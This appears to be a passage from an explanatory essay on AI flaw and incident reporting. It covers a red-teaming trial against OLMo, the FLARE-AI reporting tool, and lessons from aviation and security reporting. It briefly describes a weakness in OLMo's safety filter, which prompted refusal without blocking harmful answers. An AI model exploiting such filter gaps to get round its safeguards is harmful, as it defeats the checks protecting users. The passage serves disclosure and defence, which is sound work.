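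One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts. The $50 prize helped him, but he was frustrated again when attacks on the safeguards stopped qualifying for it. He learned to show that failures were systematic, and left with $2,350. His experience suggests that security researchers can adapt to AI flaws, but he had repeated conversations with the judges, and a company could not easily offer those to thousands of people online. Each report needed something like a small scientific peer review. The organisers' software also recorded every prompt and answer, which made it harder for participants to hide cases where OLMo had behaved well.

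While handling the reports, the judges discovered that OLMo's safety filter had a more permissive setting than they expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse but did not block the answer. An outsider who tested the filter by itself could have missed this, because the weakness was in how the filter and the model worked together.

The trial shows that the reporting process can work, but not that it makes products safer. It was a weak test of the independent panel because the judges came from OLMo's own safety programme, and other staff were there to help participants argue their case. OLMo is also a general-purpose model that anyone can question as often as they like, whereas someone rejected by a fraud classifier can't run it again.

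### One report for many recipients

A flaw in a widely used technique can affect several companies at once, and reporting it to each of them takes a lot of work. In a 2025 position paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that legally protect good-faith researchers, and a better way to pass reports to everyone affected. The paper brought together specialists in security, machine learning, law and policy to propose these changes, but did not test them.

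In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that mainly aims to make the third change. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. OpenAI's form for security researchers had 7 fields, while one from MITRE had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Four accepted reports only about the company's own products, so a researcher who found a flaw affecting several developers had to fill in several different forms.

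FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even sending evidence of such material can be illegal, so the tool directs people to the proper authorities in those cases. The other two answers determine which questions follow. The full form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, databases and security agencies at once.

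This way, the reporter doesn't have to choose between a safety form and a security form. The hospital in the triage example could tell everyone who needs to know that a patient has died and that someone may have acted deliberately. But FLARE-AI doesn't prepare the reports that regulators require, so the hospital would still have to file those separately.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. The two largest groups were 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. Security researchers also used early versions of the tool to report real flaws they had already found, which helped the designers remove confusing terms and add an "unknown" option. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

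The list of organisations also includes no hospital, carmaker, insurer or benefits agency, whose staff are among the people most likely to see narrow AI fail. These staff may need to be asked different questions. For example, a benefits office would know how many appeals had succeeded but might not know which model version had made the decisions.

### What aviation and security can teach

In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, Violet Turri of the Software Engineering Institute draws lessons from the older reporting systems in aviation and security (Turri, 2026). She notes that aviation authorities collect first-hand accounts, investigate them and share the results, and that people can report confidentially. From security she takes unique identifiers, a standard vocabulary and sharing between organisations. She suggests a compulsory federal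 collection of AI incidents, an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, and a register of AI systems set up before any incident occurs.

The aviation system works partly because pilots have little to fear from using it. NASA, not the aviation regulator, runs the system, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot describes reporting that he briefly entered restricted airspace near an airport. Another radio call had covered part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and he thought he had permission to enter. Nobody was hurt, but a confidential report like this can reveal a dangerous way of phrasing instructions.

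An AI company has more reason to stay silent about an accident than about a break-in. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) that product liability makes accident reports politically difficult to collect, while companies already cooperate on security. A company that reports a break-in can place part of the blame on the intruder, but an accident report may be used against it in court. According to a note from the AI Incident Database, many companies do record complaints and bugs, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports under other names.

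Voluntary reporting alone is unlikely to be enough. CSET found that it missed incidents in health care, where hospitals and doctors worry about lawsuits. A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of deaths and disrupted infrastructure, and make reports of near misses voluntary. This seems sensible for cars, but it could leave out the false accusations and wrongful rejections that account for much of the harm from classifiers.

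For now, public databases fill the gap, and they depend heavily on the press. The title of McGregor's talk refers to the number of reports in the AI Incident Database, and several reports may describe the same incident. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* finds such databases useful but limited in coverage and consistency. Suppose there are 1,000 robotaxi crashes and 1,000 wrongful benefit refusals, and journalists cover 20% of the crashes but only 0.1% of the refusals. A database built from that coverage would contain 200 crashes and one refusal.

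Turri's proposed register could help with this if it also recorded how many decisions each system makes. Regulators could then ask a benefits agency that reports no incidents how many people it refused, how many appealed and how many of those appeals succeeded. That would reveal some errors that no single applicant could recognise and no journalist has heard about.
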